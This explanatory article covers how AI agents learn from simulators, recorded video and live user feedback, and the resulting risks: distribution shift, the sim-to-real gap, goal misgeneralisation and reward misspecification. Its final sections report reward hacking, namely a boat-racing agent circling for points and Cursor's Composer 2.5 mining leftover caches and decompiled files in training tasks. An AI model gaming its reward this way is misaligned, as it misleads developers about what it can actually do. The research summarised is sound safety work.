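# Safety risks when agents learn from simulated environments, internet video and live human feedback

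## How agents learn from simulators, recorded video and live users

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions, and by acting changes what it observes next. A robot arm on a packing line can be an agent, as can a program that clicks through web pages or a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Most current agents start from a model trained on text and images, which prepares them poorly for acting. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested two of Google's general-purpose Gemini models in ten game and research environments, using keyboard and mouse controls. The smaller model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%, even though the team had put considerable effort into the prompts.

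Developers therefore add other kinds of experience. They let the agent practice in a simulated environment, train it on recordings of people at work, or deploy it and turn users' reactions into a training signal. Each source omits or distorts something, and the omission may not lower the agent's score in training. For example, a delivery robot can score perfectly in a simulated house that has no children in it. The safety risks in this field come largely from such gaps. Explaining how they arise requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can improve by trial and error.

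### A robot, a cup and an objective

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and set it on the living-room table. Several times a second it receives an *observation*, which consists of a camera image, the angles of its joints and perhaps the pressure on its fingers. The observation covers only part of the true state of the house, and leaves out whether the cup has a hairline crack or whether someone is about to come round the corner. The robot responds with an *action*, such as a small change in wheel speed or grip. The *policy*, written π in textbooks, is the rule that picks the action from what the robot has observed so far. In practice it is usually a neural network, and training the policy means adjusting the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, recorded step by step from the command to the end of the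 attempt.

After each step the training program computes a *reward*, a number that training tries to make as large as possible over time. Let the reward be 1 at the moment the cup stands on the table, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The objective is then

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expectation, the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce, which vary because cups stand in different places and grips sometimes slip. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards.

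These choices can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose a careful policy delivers the cup at step 100 in nine runs out of ten, while a hasty one delivers it at step 50 in half its runs and smashes it on the way in the other half. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.33, and the hasty one 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.30. With γ = 0.98, the values are about 0.12 and 0.18, so the hasty policy ranks higher. Because the reward has no term for breaking the cup, a change of 0.01 in the discount factor is enough to reverse the ranking. "Cup on the table" is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, which also includes an intact cup and an undamaged house.

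### Trial and error in a simulator

Reinforcement learning improves the policy by a loop. The robot attempts the task many times, and the training program adds up the discounted rewards of each rollout. It then adjusts the weights so that the actions in better-than-average rollouts become more probable and the actions in worse-than-average ones less so. The new policy produces new rollouts, and the loop starts again. In its simplest form the adjustment is

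change in weights ∝ Σₜ (R − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where R is the discounted sum that the rollout earned, b the average over recent rollouts, and π(aₜ | oₜ) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, given what it had observed by then. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. A rollout that beat the average pushes its own actions up, and one that fell short pushes them down. Nobody has to show the robot how to hold a cup.

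The loop needs many attempts, which would be slow and messy with real cups. Developers therefore run most of it in a *simulator*, a program that plays the part of the world. They can write one by hand, as with a physics engine or a video game. They can also train a *world model*, which learns from data to predict what follows from an action and can then serve as a simulator. A thousand simulated kitchens can run side by side without breaking any real cups. However, the agent learns the consequences the simulator computes, even where they differ from real ones. If simulated floors are never wet, training in the simulator never penalizes a policy for moving too fast across a wet floor.

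SIMA 2 is a current agent that has learned in simulators of both types. It is a Gemini model that the SIMA Team adapted to play three-dimensional games as a person would, using screen images to choose key presses, clicks and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal data. The team first trained it on human play, then applied reinforcement learning to tasks that each consisted of a saved game situation, a written instruction and a function that checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction. In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its action training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. The team warns against reading much into the comparison with people, because people tended to fail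 by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by exploring badly.

The same agent has trained inside a learned simulator. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a general-purpose world model that turns a text description into a world that a user or an agent can move through. The model generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description and the actions so far. It receives the agent's actions but not the agent's goal, so it acts only as the environment. A world stays largely consistent for a few minutes, but small inaccuracies tend to build up, and an agent can take only a limited range of actions. Its successor Genie 4, which Google unveiled in late October 2026 according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, adds sound and free editing of a running world. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, interactions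 are still limited to a few minutes, and possible future uses include worlds in which agents like SIMA learn new skills.

Generated worlds have no built-in score, so the SIMA Team used a separate Gemini model to provide the reward. It watched a video of each attempt and rated it from 0 to 100 against a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had tuned the rubric until the ratings agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples. SIMA 2 then trained on its own rated attempts in generated city scenes. Scores rose on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where the agent had not trained. Most of the tasks involved finding the way to something, such as a red mushroom, so the results provide little evidence yet about tasks that require finer work with the hands.

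### Copying recorded behaviour

Imitation learning does without the trial and error. Its plainest form is *behaviour cloning*: the developer collects recordings in which each observation comes with the action that a demonstrator took, and trains the policy to predict that action. For the household robot, the recordings might come from people who steered the same robot by remote control through a few thousand cup deliveries. The adjustment of the weights looks familiar:

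change in weights ∝ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum now runs over the demonstrator's actions instead of the robot's own, and the factor (R − b) is gone. Training raises the probability of every recorded action by the same rule, whether it was a neat grip or a fumble, because the data doesn't label which is which. But the robot learns passable behaviour without first breaking many cups, and it picks up habits that no designer thought to include in a reward, such as walking round the dog.

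Remote-control recordings are scarce. Ordinary video is plentiful, but it shows the screen or the hand without recording the key presses or muscle movements. An *inverse dynamics model* can infer these missing actions by comparing the frames before and after each one. Standard Intelligence used this method to build FDM-1, a model that operates computers. According to *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, used it to label a far larger collection of video, and then trained FDM-1 to predict the next key press or mouse movement. The company's demonstrations show FDM-1 shaping a gear in a 3D design program and, after training on less than an hour of extra driving data, steering a real car with the arrow keys. These demonstrations of the company's own product are better evidence that the method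 can work than of how reliably it works.

### Reactions of users in service

The third source, *live feedback*, is available only once people are using the agent. It consists of their ratings, replies and behaviour. The owner of the cup robot, for example, might say thank you, sigh, or get up and move the cup. A developer can record these responses, turn them into numbers, and use those numbers in place of the simulator's reward. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in the simulator, except that the consequences are real, because the rollouts happen in somebody's living room, and the score depends on what a person noticed and how that person responded.

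Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, applies this to Composer, its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Updating this often keeps the data *on-policy* or nearly so, meaning that the version being trained is also the one that produced the data. When the two versions differ, the formula above credits or blames actions that the current version may no longer take.

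Jackson and colleagues train on live users because they find the person giving the instructions the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate. Simulated environments remain the main training method for coding models, and the researchers consider them unusually faithful, since a computer can imitate a computer far more closely than it can imitate a kitchen. Models of users exist, but they introduce their own errors. Training on real users removes those errors, but the reward can still be wrong, because a programmer who accepts a change has shown only that it looked acceptable at the time.

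### What each source supplies and lacks

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Consequences of the agent's own actions, in any quantity and at no real cost | Exactness: the consequences are approximate, and whatever the simulator omits never happens |
| Recorded video | The behaviour of people in real situations, in very large amounts | The actions behind the picture, any reward, and the intentions of the person recorded |
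| Live users | Real people's reactions to the agent's real work | Verified judgements: a reaction does not establish that the work was right |

Few serious systems rely on a single row of this table. Recordings of human play make up most of SIMA 2's game data by volume. Some of the players described their actions only afterwards, and the SIMA Team notes that these descriptions are not causally tied to what the player intended at the time. Reinforcement learning then starts from the policy trained on this data, which determines what the agent will try and so what it can be rewarded for. In the Genie 3 experiment, learned models generated both the world and the scores, and the reported gains are points on the scoring model's own scale. The team's experiment in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, is a firmer check. A Gemini model scored the agent's attempts there too,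 but people afterwards instructed the agent through the actual game, and it got much further than before, far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

Composer was also built in stages. Composer 2 began from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor then added further pretraining and reinforcement learning. The main lesson in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is that training should scale up while staying close to the work the model will do in use. The gains from live users that Jackson and colleagues report are for an earlier version, Composer 1.5.

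Training on several sources in sequence can weaken an agent even when no single source is at fault, because later training can erode what the agent learned earlier. After both stages of game training, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower in relative terms than its base model on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a test of graduate-level science. The SIMA Team calls the regression minor, but a loss of that size seems worth watching in an agent that is supposed to reason about its actions.

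Faults can also carry over from one source to the next. Suppose the people in the cup robot's training videos mostly carried empty cups, and carried them at a tilt. The cloned policy tilts them too. The simulator does not model liquids, so reinforcement learning does not penalize the tilt and makes the robot faster. In service, the owner sees a cup arrive promptly and says thank you, without noticing the coffee spilled on the hall carpet. The tilt came from the videos, and the simulator training and the owner's feedback each reinforced it.

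An owner who stepped in the puddle would complain, and the complaint would contain information that was in neither the videos nor the simulator. Combining sources helps when a later one contains information that earlier ones lacked. For live feedback to do this, the user has to notice the damage, connect it with the robot, and react while the developer is still collecting reactions to that delivery. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, so a fault that takes a month to surface would not affect their responses.

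## Distribution shift between training and use

The cup robot's tilt did no damage in the recordings, where most of the cups were empty, but it spilled coffee in a house where they were full. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between how often situations occur in an agent's training and how often they occur in use. The agent can meet situations that were absent from its training, or situations that were rare in training can become common.

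### Changes in the view, the physics and the people

Sometimes the world works as before and only the agent's observations change. For example, the evening light may be yellower than in the training images, somebody may knock the camera a few degrees to one side, or the table may stand against a different wall. An agent that operates a computer faces the same problem when a shop redesigns its web page and moves the checkout button.

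A change in *dynamics* means that the same action has a different effect. For example, a robot's wheels may slip on a polished floor, or a worn motor may respond a tenth of a second late. For a computer agent, a software update could make the key that used to save a file close it instead, without changing how the screen looks. These changes can be harder to detect than a moved camera, because nothing looks unusual until the agent has acted.

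The people around an agent can also differ between training and use. A robot trained among adults who step aside may meet a toddler who reaches for a cup. Formally, this is a change in the environment's dynamics, but developers can't measure a toddler's behavior the way they measure friction. Simulators typically represent people as simplified agents with fixed movement patterns and basic reactions to the robot, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025). An agent can also cause a shift itself, when a small error takes it into a situation that no demonstrator encountered.

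### What a training score leaves out

Let θ stand for a situation, p(θ) for how often it comes up in training, and V(π, θ) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in that situation. The training objective is then a weighted average:

J(π) = Σ p(θ) · V(π, θ), summed over all situations θ

The training objective weights situations by how often they occur, so a situation that never occurs has no effect on it. If no toddler ever appears in the training simulator, a driving policy that would stop for a toddler can score exactly the same as one that would drive on. Which policy the agent learns then depends on details such as the network's design and initial parameters. Longer training doesn't help, and neither does a test set from the same simulator, because it contains no toddlers either.

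Rare situations have only a small effect on an agent's average score in training. Suppose every run is scored from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best possible in that situation, and toddlers appear in 1% of training runs. A policy that fails whenever a toddler appears loses at most 0.01 from its average score. That loss is easy to miss, because training usually stops a little short of the optimum anyway. In a home where a toddler is present half the time, the same policy loses up to 0.5.

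### The gap between simulation and reality

Moving from a simulator to a real robot usually changes observations and dynamics together. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in how well one policy does in them. For dynamics, they define the reality gap as

G_dyn = E [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

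Here T(· | s, a) gives the probabilities of what happens next when the agent takes action a in state s. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the average E runs over states and actions that occur in reality. A matching formula compares simulated with real sensor readings. The performance gap is simpler:

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

How much a simulator's errors matter depends on the policy. A robot that grips every cup firmly may do equally well with right and wrong friction values, while one that slides cups a precise distance across the table may fail because of a small error. A simulator therefore doesn't need to copy reality exactly, which Aljalbout and colleagues consider unachievable anyway. But a policy that drops every cup in both simulation and reality has no performance gap between the two, so a small gap doesn't prove that a policy works well.

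Much of the reality gap comes from simplifications that keep simulators fast. Most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid, but real arms bend and vibrate under load. They often reduce the contact between a finger and a cup to a few points with simple friction, although real materials deform, stick and slip. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under load, so a real motor can deliver less torque than the simulated one when the robot accelerates hardest. Even a good physical model needs the right values for mass and friction, which are hard to measure and can change as parts wear. A delivery policy could pass every test in its first week and start dropping cups a year later, once the finger pads have worn smooth.

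### Domain randomisation

Since developers cannot build the one correct simulator, they often train on many slightly different ones. In *domain randomisation* they choose a set of simulator parameters and a range for each. For the cup robot these might be a floor friction between 0.3 and 0.9, a cup weight between 100 and 500 grams, and a motor delay between 10 and 60 milliseconds. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) sets out the standard procedure. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a value for every parameter, with all values in a range equally likely, and builds an environment from them. It runs the policy there, updates the weights in the usual way, and draws new values for the next episode. The reward and the discount factor stay the same throughout. If ξ (xi) stands for one draw of all the parameters, training looks for the policy that maximizes

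E [ J(π, ξ) ], averaged over all draws ξ from the ranges

The developer hopes that the real house will behave like one more draw.

OpenAI made the method famous with a robot hand. In 2018 it used randomised simulation to train a policy that could turn a block in the fingers of a real hand. In 2019 it moved on to a Rubik's Cube, using a training program that automatically widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. Training in simulation has since worked for four-legged robots on rough ground and for racing drones, which Aljalbout and colleagues note have beaten human champions.

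Some theory also supports this hope. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a family of environments with adjustable parameters such as friction. They prove that under mild conditions a policy can transfer successfully without any practice in the real world. Their analysis also shows that memory is important. A robot that remembers its last few steps can work out how slippery the floor is and adjust, whereas one without memory has to drive the same way on every floor.

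The method fails if reality lies outside the range. A policy is then unlikely to transfer well, as *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021) points out. If a customer waxes the floor until its friction falls below 0.3, the developer can lower the limit and train again. In other cases no setting of the available parameters matches reality. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why, using the equations that govern a walking robot. They show that changing parameters such as mass or friction has the same effect as keeping the standard values and adding an extra torque at the joints:

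total torque = τ_input + τ_DR(s, ξ)

Here τ_input is the torque the policy commands, and τ_DR is the extra torque, which depends on the robot's state s and the drawn parameters ξ. Domain randomisation can prepare a robot only for extra torques that some setting of the parameters produces. Simplified motor models leave out the speed-dependent friction and gear lag of real joints. Some properties, such as the softness of a contact, often can't be changed during training.

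Cha and colleagues therefore add the disturbances directly. At the start of each episode, they give a small neural network random weights, and the network computes an extra torque for each joint from the robot's current state. The network is meant to produce a wider variety of disturbances than the simulator's parameters can, and it is not fitted to real data. The team reports better robustness than with existing methods, both in simulation and on TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid robot. This supports their diagnosis, although the evidence comes from one robot and from the method's inventors.

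Making every range very wide can make the policy too cautious. Suppose the cup robot can drive fast or slowly. On dry floors, fast driving is worth 0.9 and slow driving 0.7, because a later delivery counts for less. On wet floors, the values are 0.2 and 0.6. If one simulated floor in ten is wet, fast driving averages 0.83 and slow driving 0.69. If half are wet, the averages are 0.55 and 0.65. A robot without memory then learns to drive slowly everywhere, even for a customer whose floors are always dry. This is a nuisance in a cup robot, but an overly cautious walking robot could fall if it needs a quick step to keep its balance.

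*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. It recommends measuring the important dynamics first, randomising the uncertainty that remains, and testing on settings kept out of training. *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* offers a way to measure the dynamics using ordinary real-world camera images, so that a narrower range of randomisation is enough.

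### Robot policies under perturbation

Recent tests measure how much worse robot policies perform when a developer deliberately changes their surroundings. Most of these tests use *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them.

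| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in new pose | Light | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

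A model's score on the standard tasks poorly predicts its scores under changed conditions. π0-fast has the lowest score of the five models on the standard tasks but the highest when the camera moves. π0 and UniVLA differ by one point on the standard tasks, but from a new starting pose UniVLA succeeds about half the time and π0 hardly ever. A camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal because it keeps a stable close-up view when the main camera moves.

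Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but only some were. In some tests they turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, as an accidental knock might. In others they moved it up to twice as far from the scene or swung it around by 15 degrees or more. The layout tests are more informative. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where things stand. Two changes at once also hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict, which matters because several things usually change together in a real home.

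More varied training helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, which raised its overall success rate on their 10,030 altered tasks from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a new pose. The team used the same automated method to create the training and test variations, so the camera result mostly shows that a policy can handle a range of variation it was trained on.

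Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 reached 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the altered ones without additional training. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) addresses the starting-pose problem by describing movements relative to the robot's current view instead of in fixed room coordinates. Its model succeeded in 66.0% of tasks with a new starting pose and 69.7% with a moved camera.

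How much a model's success rate drops still depends on the severity of the disturbance. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests each disturbance at three levels. For the LIBERO version of GR00T-N1.7, success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera shift grew, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors in the reported position of the robot's hand grew. Paraphrasing the instruction made almost no difference. All these tests took place in simulation, so they cover only changes that a simulator can represent.

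Games allow a broader test because a new game changes the look, menus and rules at once. SIMA 1 had learned what a campfire was in other games but had trouble applying the idea in ASKA, where campfires look different. *SIMA 2* reports that the newer agent found a campfire in ASKA and outperformed SIMA 1 by more than 10% in both ASKA and Minecraft. For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who were familiar with video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team judges that SIMA 2 is approaching that level.

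The comparison holds only for the first few minutes, because the people picked up the mechanics of each game within two or three tasks. Minecraft is also so popular that the Gemini model underlying SIMA 2 already contained a good deal of information about it. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is the better test of performance in an unfamiliar world.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

New lighting can make a robot less skilful, but Fei and colleagues also found a failure in which the robot kept its skill and did the wrong task. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original object.

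*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in reinforcement learning. The paper calls the reward used in training the *intended objective* and the goal that fits the agent's behaviour the *behavioural objective*. The two objectives lead to similar behaviour in training but different behaviour in the new environment.

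Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained on a wide variety of program-generated levels, but the coin was always at the far right. It learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

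This behavior fits either of two goals, "go right" or "go to the wall at the end". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. The agent's *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different proxy. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them.

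A success rate alone can hide all this, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which looks like a partial success. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference could come from the trained agent dodging monsters and lava better.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from incompetence. An incompetent agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly, and any harm it does is mostly accidental. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to pursue an outcome nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish the two. They calculate how probable a recorded rollout would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. If the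 reward is low and the first probability is higher, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for most agents researchers still have to infer the goal from behaviour.

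This failure also differs from a wrong reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and only the coin earned points. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin scores zero, while a robot that knocks over a vase as it brings a cup to the table still earns its full reward, because the designer left the vase out of the reward function. Checking the reward function more carefully would have helped prevent the robot's mistake but not the CoinRun agent's.

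### Whether more varied training removes it

The levels in CoinRun already varied a great deal, but the coin's position did not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

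Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common levels that reveal a wrong goal need to be in training. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do badly there. Their first theorem generalises the arithmetic of the toddler example. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and training stops once the agent's score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can still reach that score.

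In two of three maze games, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, meaning that the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behaviour. In the third game, about 1% was enough. No single percentage seems to be safe across environments, and a developer who doesn't know which wrong goal to expect cannot count the distinguishing levels anyway.

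Their alternative is to look for such levels automatically. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the reward it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = best possible V in θ − V(π, θ)

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret (the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets) when the cheese is there, and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary, a program that picks levels with high regret, will therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise within the levels the adversary can choose from.

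In practice the method helped but did not always work. In one maze game, all the regret-based variants succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomisation needed about 10%. In the hardest game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, but chests were plentiful in training and keys scarce, so it learned to hoard keys. The most flexible adversary did worse in this game than plain domain randomisation. It estimated the best possible reward from the best result the agent had ever achieved, so levels in which the agent had never done well appeared to have little regret. When the researchers computed the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but hardly in a household, this adversary succeeded in all three games, even with very few distinguishing levels.

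If there are no distinguishing levels, the adversary has nothing to select, unless it can create them by editing other levels. The approach also requires the reward to be correct in those rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, since a designer can easily get the reward wrong for a situation that rarely comes up.

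## Reward misspecification in simulated environments

A reward is *misspecified* when it scores some behaviour differently from how the designer would judge it. The mistake can affect common situations as well as rare ones. The cup robot's reward ignores breakages, so it is wrong in every room the robot enters, and the simulator computes it exactly as written millions of times. Unlike the correct reward in CoinRun, a misspecified reward causes problems even when the agent learns exactly what the reward specifies, and longer training can make them worse.

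### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the proxy reward with the *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the objective J(π) computed with each. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

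J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress but is a loss. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a disagreement.

Suppose the cup robot can follow one of three policies for a day. The proxy is the number of deliveries, but for the owner, each breakage cancels out the value of three deliveries.

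| Policy | Deliveries (proxy) | Breakages | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hasty | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The proxy ranks hasty above careful, but the owner ranks them the other way round, so the rewards are hackable. A cruder proxy that gives the robot 1 for any day with at least one delivery does better here. The three policies then score 0, 1 and 1. Careful and hasty tie, but the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two policies, so it is unhackable on these three.

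Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe if the combined value of everything the proxy leaves out is no more than that of the least valuable thing it includes, a condition few designers could check for a real household.

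### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The crude delivery proxy was safe only because the robot had three policies to choose from. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to follow the careful or the idle policy that day. This new policy earns, on average, 3 in true reward and 0.5 from the crude proxy. The hasty policy earns 1 from both. The proxy therefore ranks the hasty policy above the coin-tossing one, even though the owner would be better off with the coin-tossing policy.

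Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general argument. If two rewards are unhackable and neither scores all policies the same, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. When an agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both rewards rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy matches this mixture at λ = α on the true reward and at λ = β on the proxy. For the hasty robot, α is 1/6 and β is 1. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

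This version needs an agent that can toss a coin once and remember the result. The paper's main theorem covers ordinary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It applies to any set of these policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every other policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Excluding bad policies doesn't avoid this result, because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic ones.

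Finite sets of policies are an exception. To show this, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into one that disagrees with it. At some point the ranking of two policies has to flip, and just before it does, the two receive equal reward. Stopping there gives a reward that differs from the true one but never reverses its ranking of any two policies, like the crude delivery proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly concerns errors in learned simulators, found that this second theorem needs one more condition. The original version required only that the set contain at least two policies that behave differently. If the set contains just the careful and the hasty robot, any other reward ranks them the same way as the true reward, ranks them the opposite way or scores them equally, so no proxy can be safe, informative and different from the true reward.

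The missing condition concerns *visit counts*, written F^π(s, a), which are the expected discounted numbers of times that policy π takes action a in state s. They determine the value of a policy:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a), summed over all states and actions

If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, then for any given reward, every difference in value between policies is a multiple of the same number. A reward that gives two policies equal value therefore gives them all equal value, and contains no information about which is better. The corrected theorem excludes this case by requiring visit counts that do not all lie on one line. The correction is minor, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, and the idle, careful and hasty robots meet the new requirement.

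Even so, the exception is of limited use to a developer. Training adjusts a network's action probabilities in tiny steps rather than choosing from a short list. The proof also constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which the developer could not write down.

### From a racing boat to deleted features

Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known early case in 2016. As Skalse and colleagues recount it, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove its boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Circling earned more reward than racing, although the designer preferred racing. The simulator had not malfunctioned, and anyone watching the screen could see what was wrong.

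Hacks in coding environments can be much harder to see. The agent works in a copy of a software project, and its reward usually comes from *tests*, short programs that check whether the software gives the right results, so passing the tests is a proxy for producing software that works.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company produces such tasks in bulk. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, its coding model, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, called feature deletion, an agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and removes a particular feature while keeping everything else working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests provide the reward. No person has to write the task, and the original code shows that a solution exists.

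But deleting a feature can leave traces. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a cache left by a checking tool, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's name and inputs. In another, it decompiled leftover program files to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. In both cases the model used leftovers to get information it was supposed to work out for itself, though Cursor does not describe it recovering the whole deleted feature in either.

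The rebuilt software may have worked well, so the harm is to what the model learns. Rewarding it for recovering a signature reinforces searching for traces of earlier code, which won't exist when a customer wants a new feature. Cursor found these hacks with automated monitoring tools but doesn't report how often they occur.

### Misbehaviour beyond the hacked task

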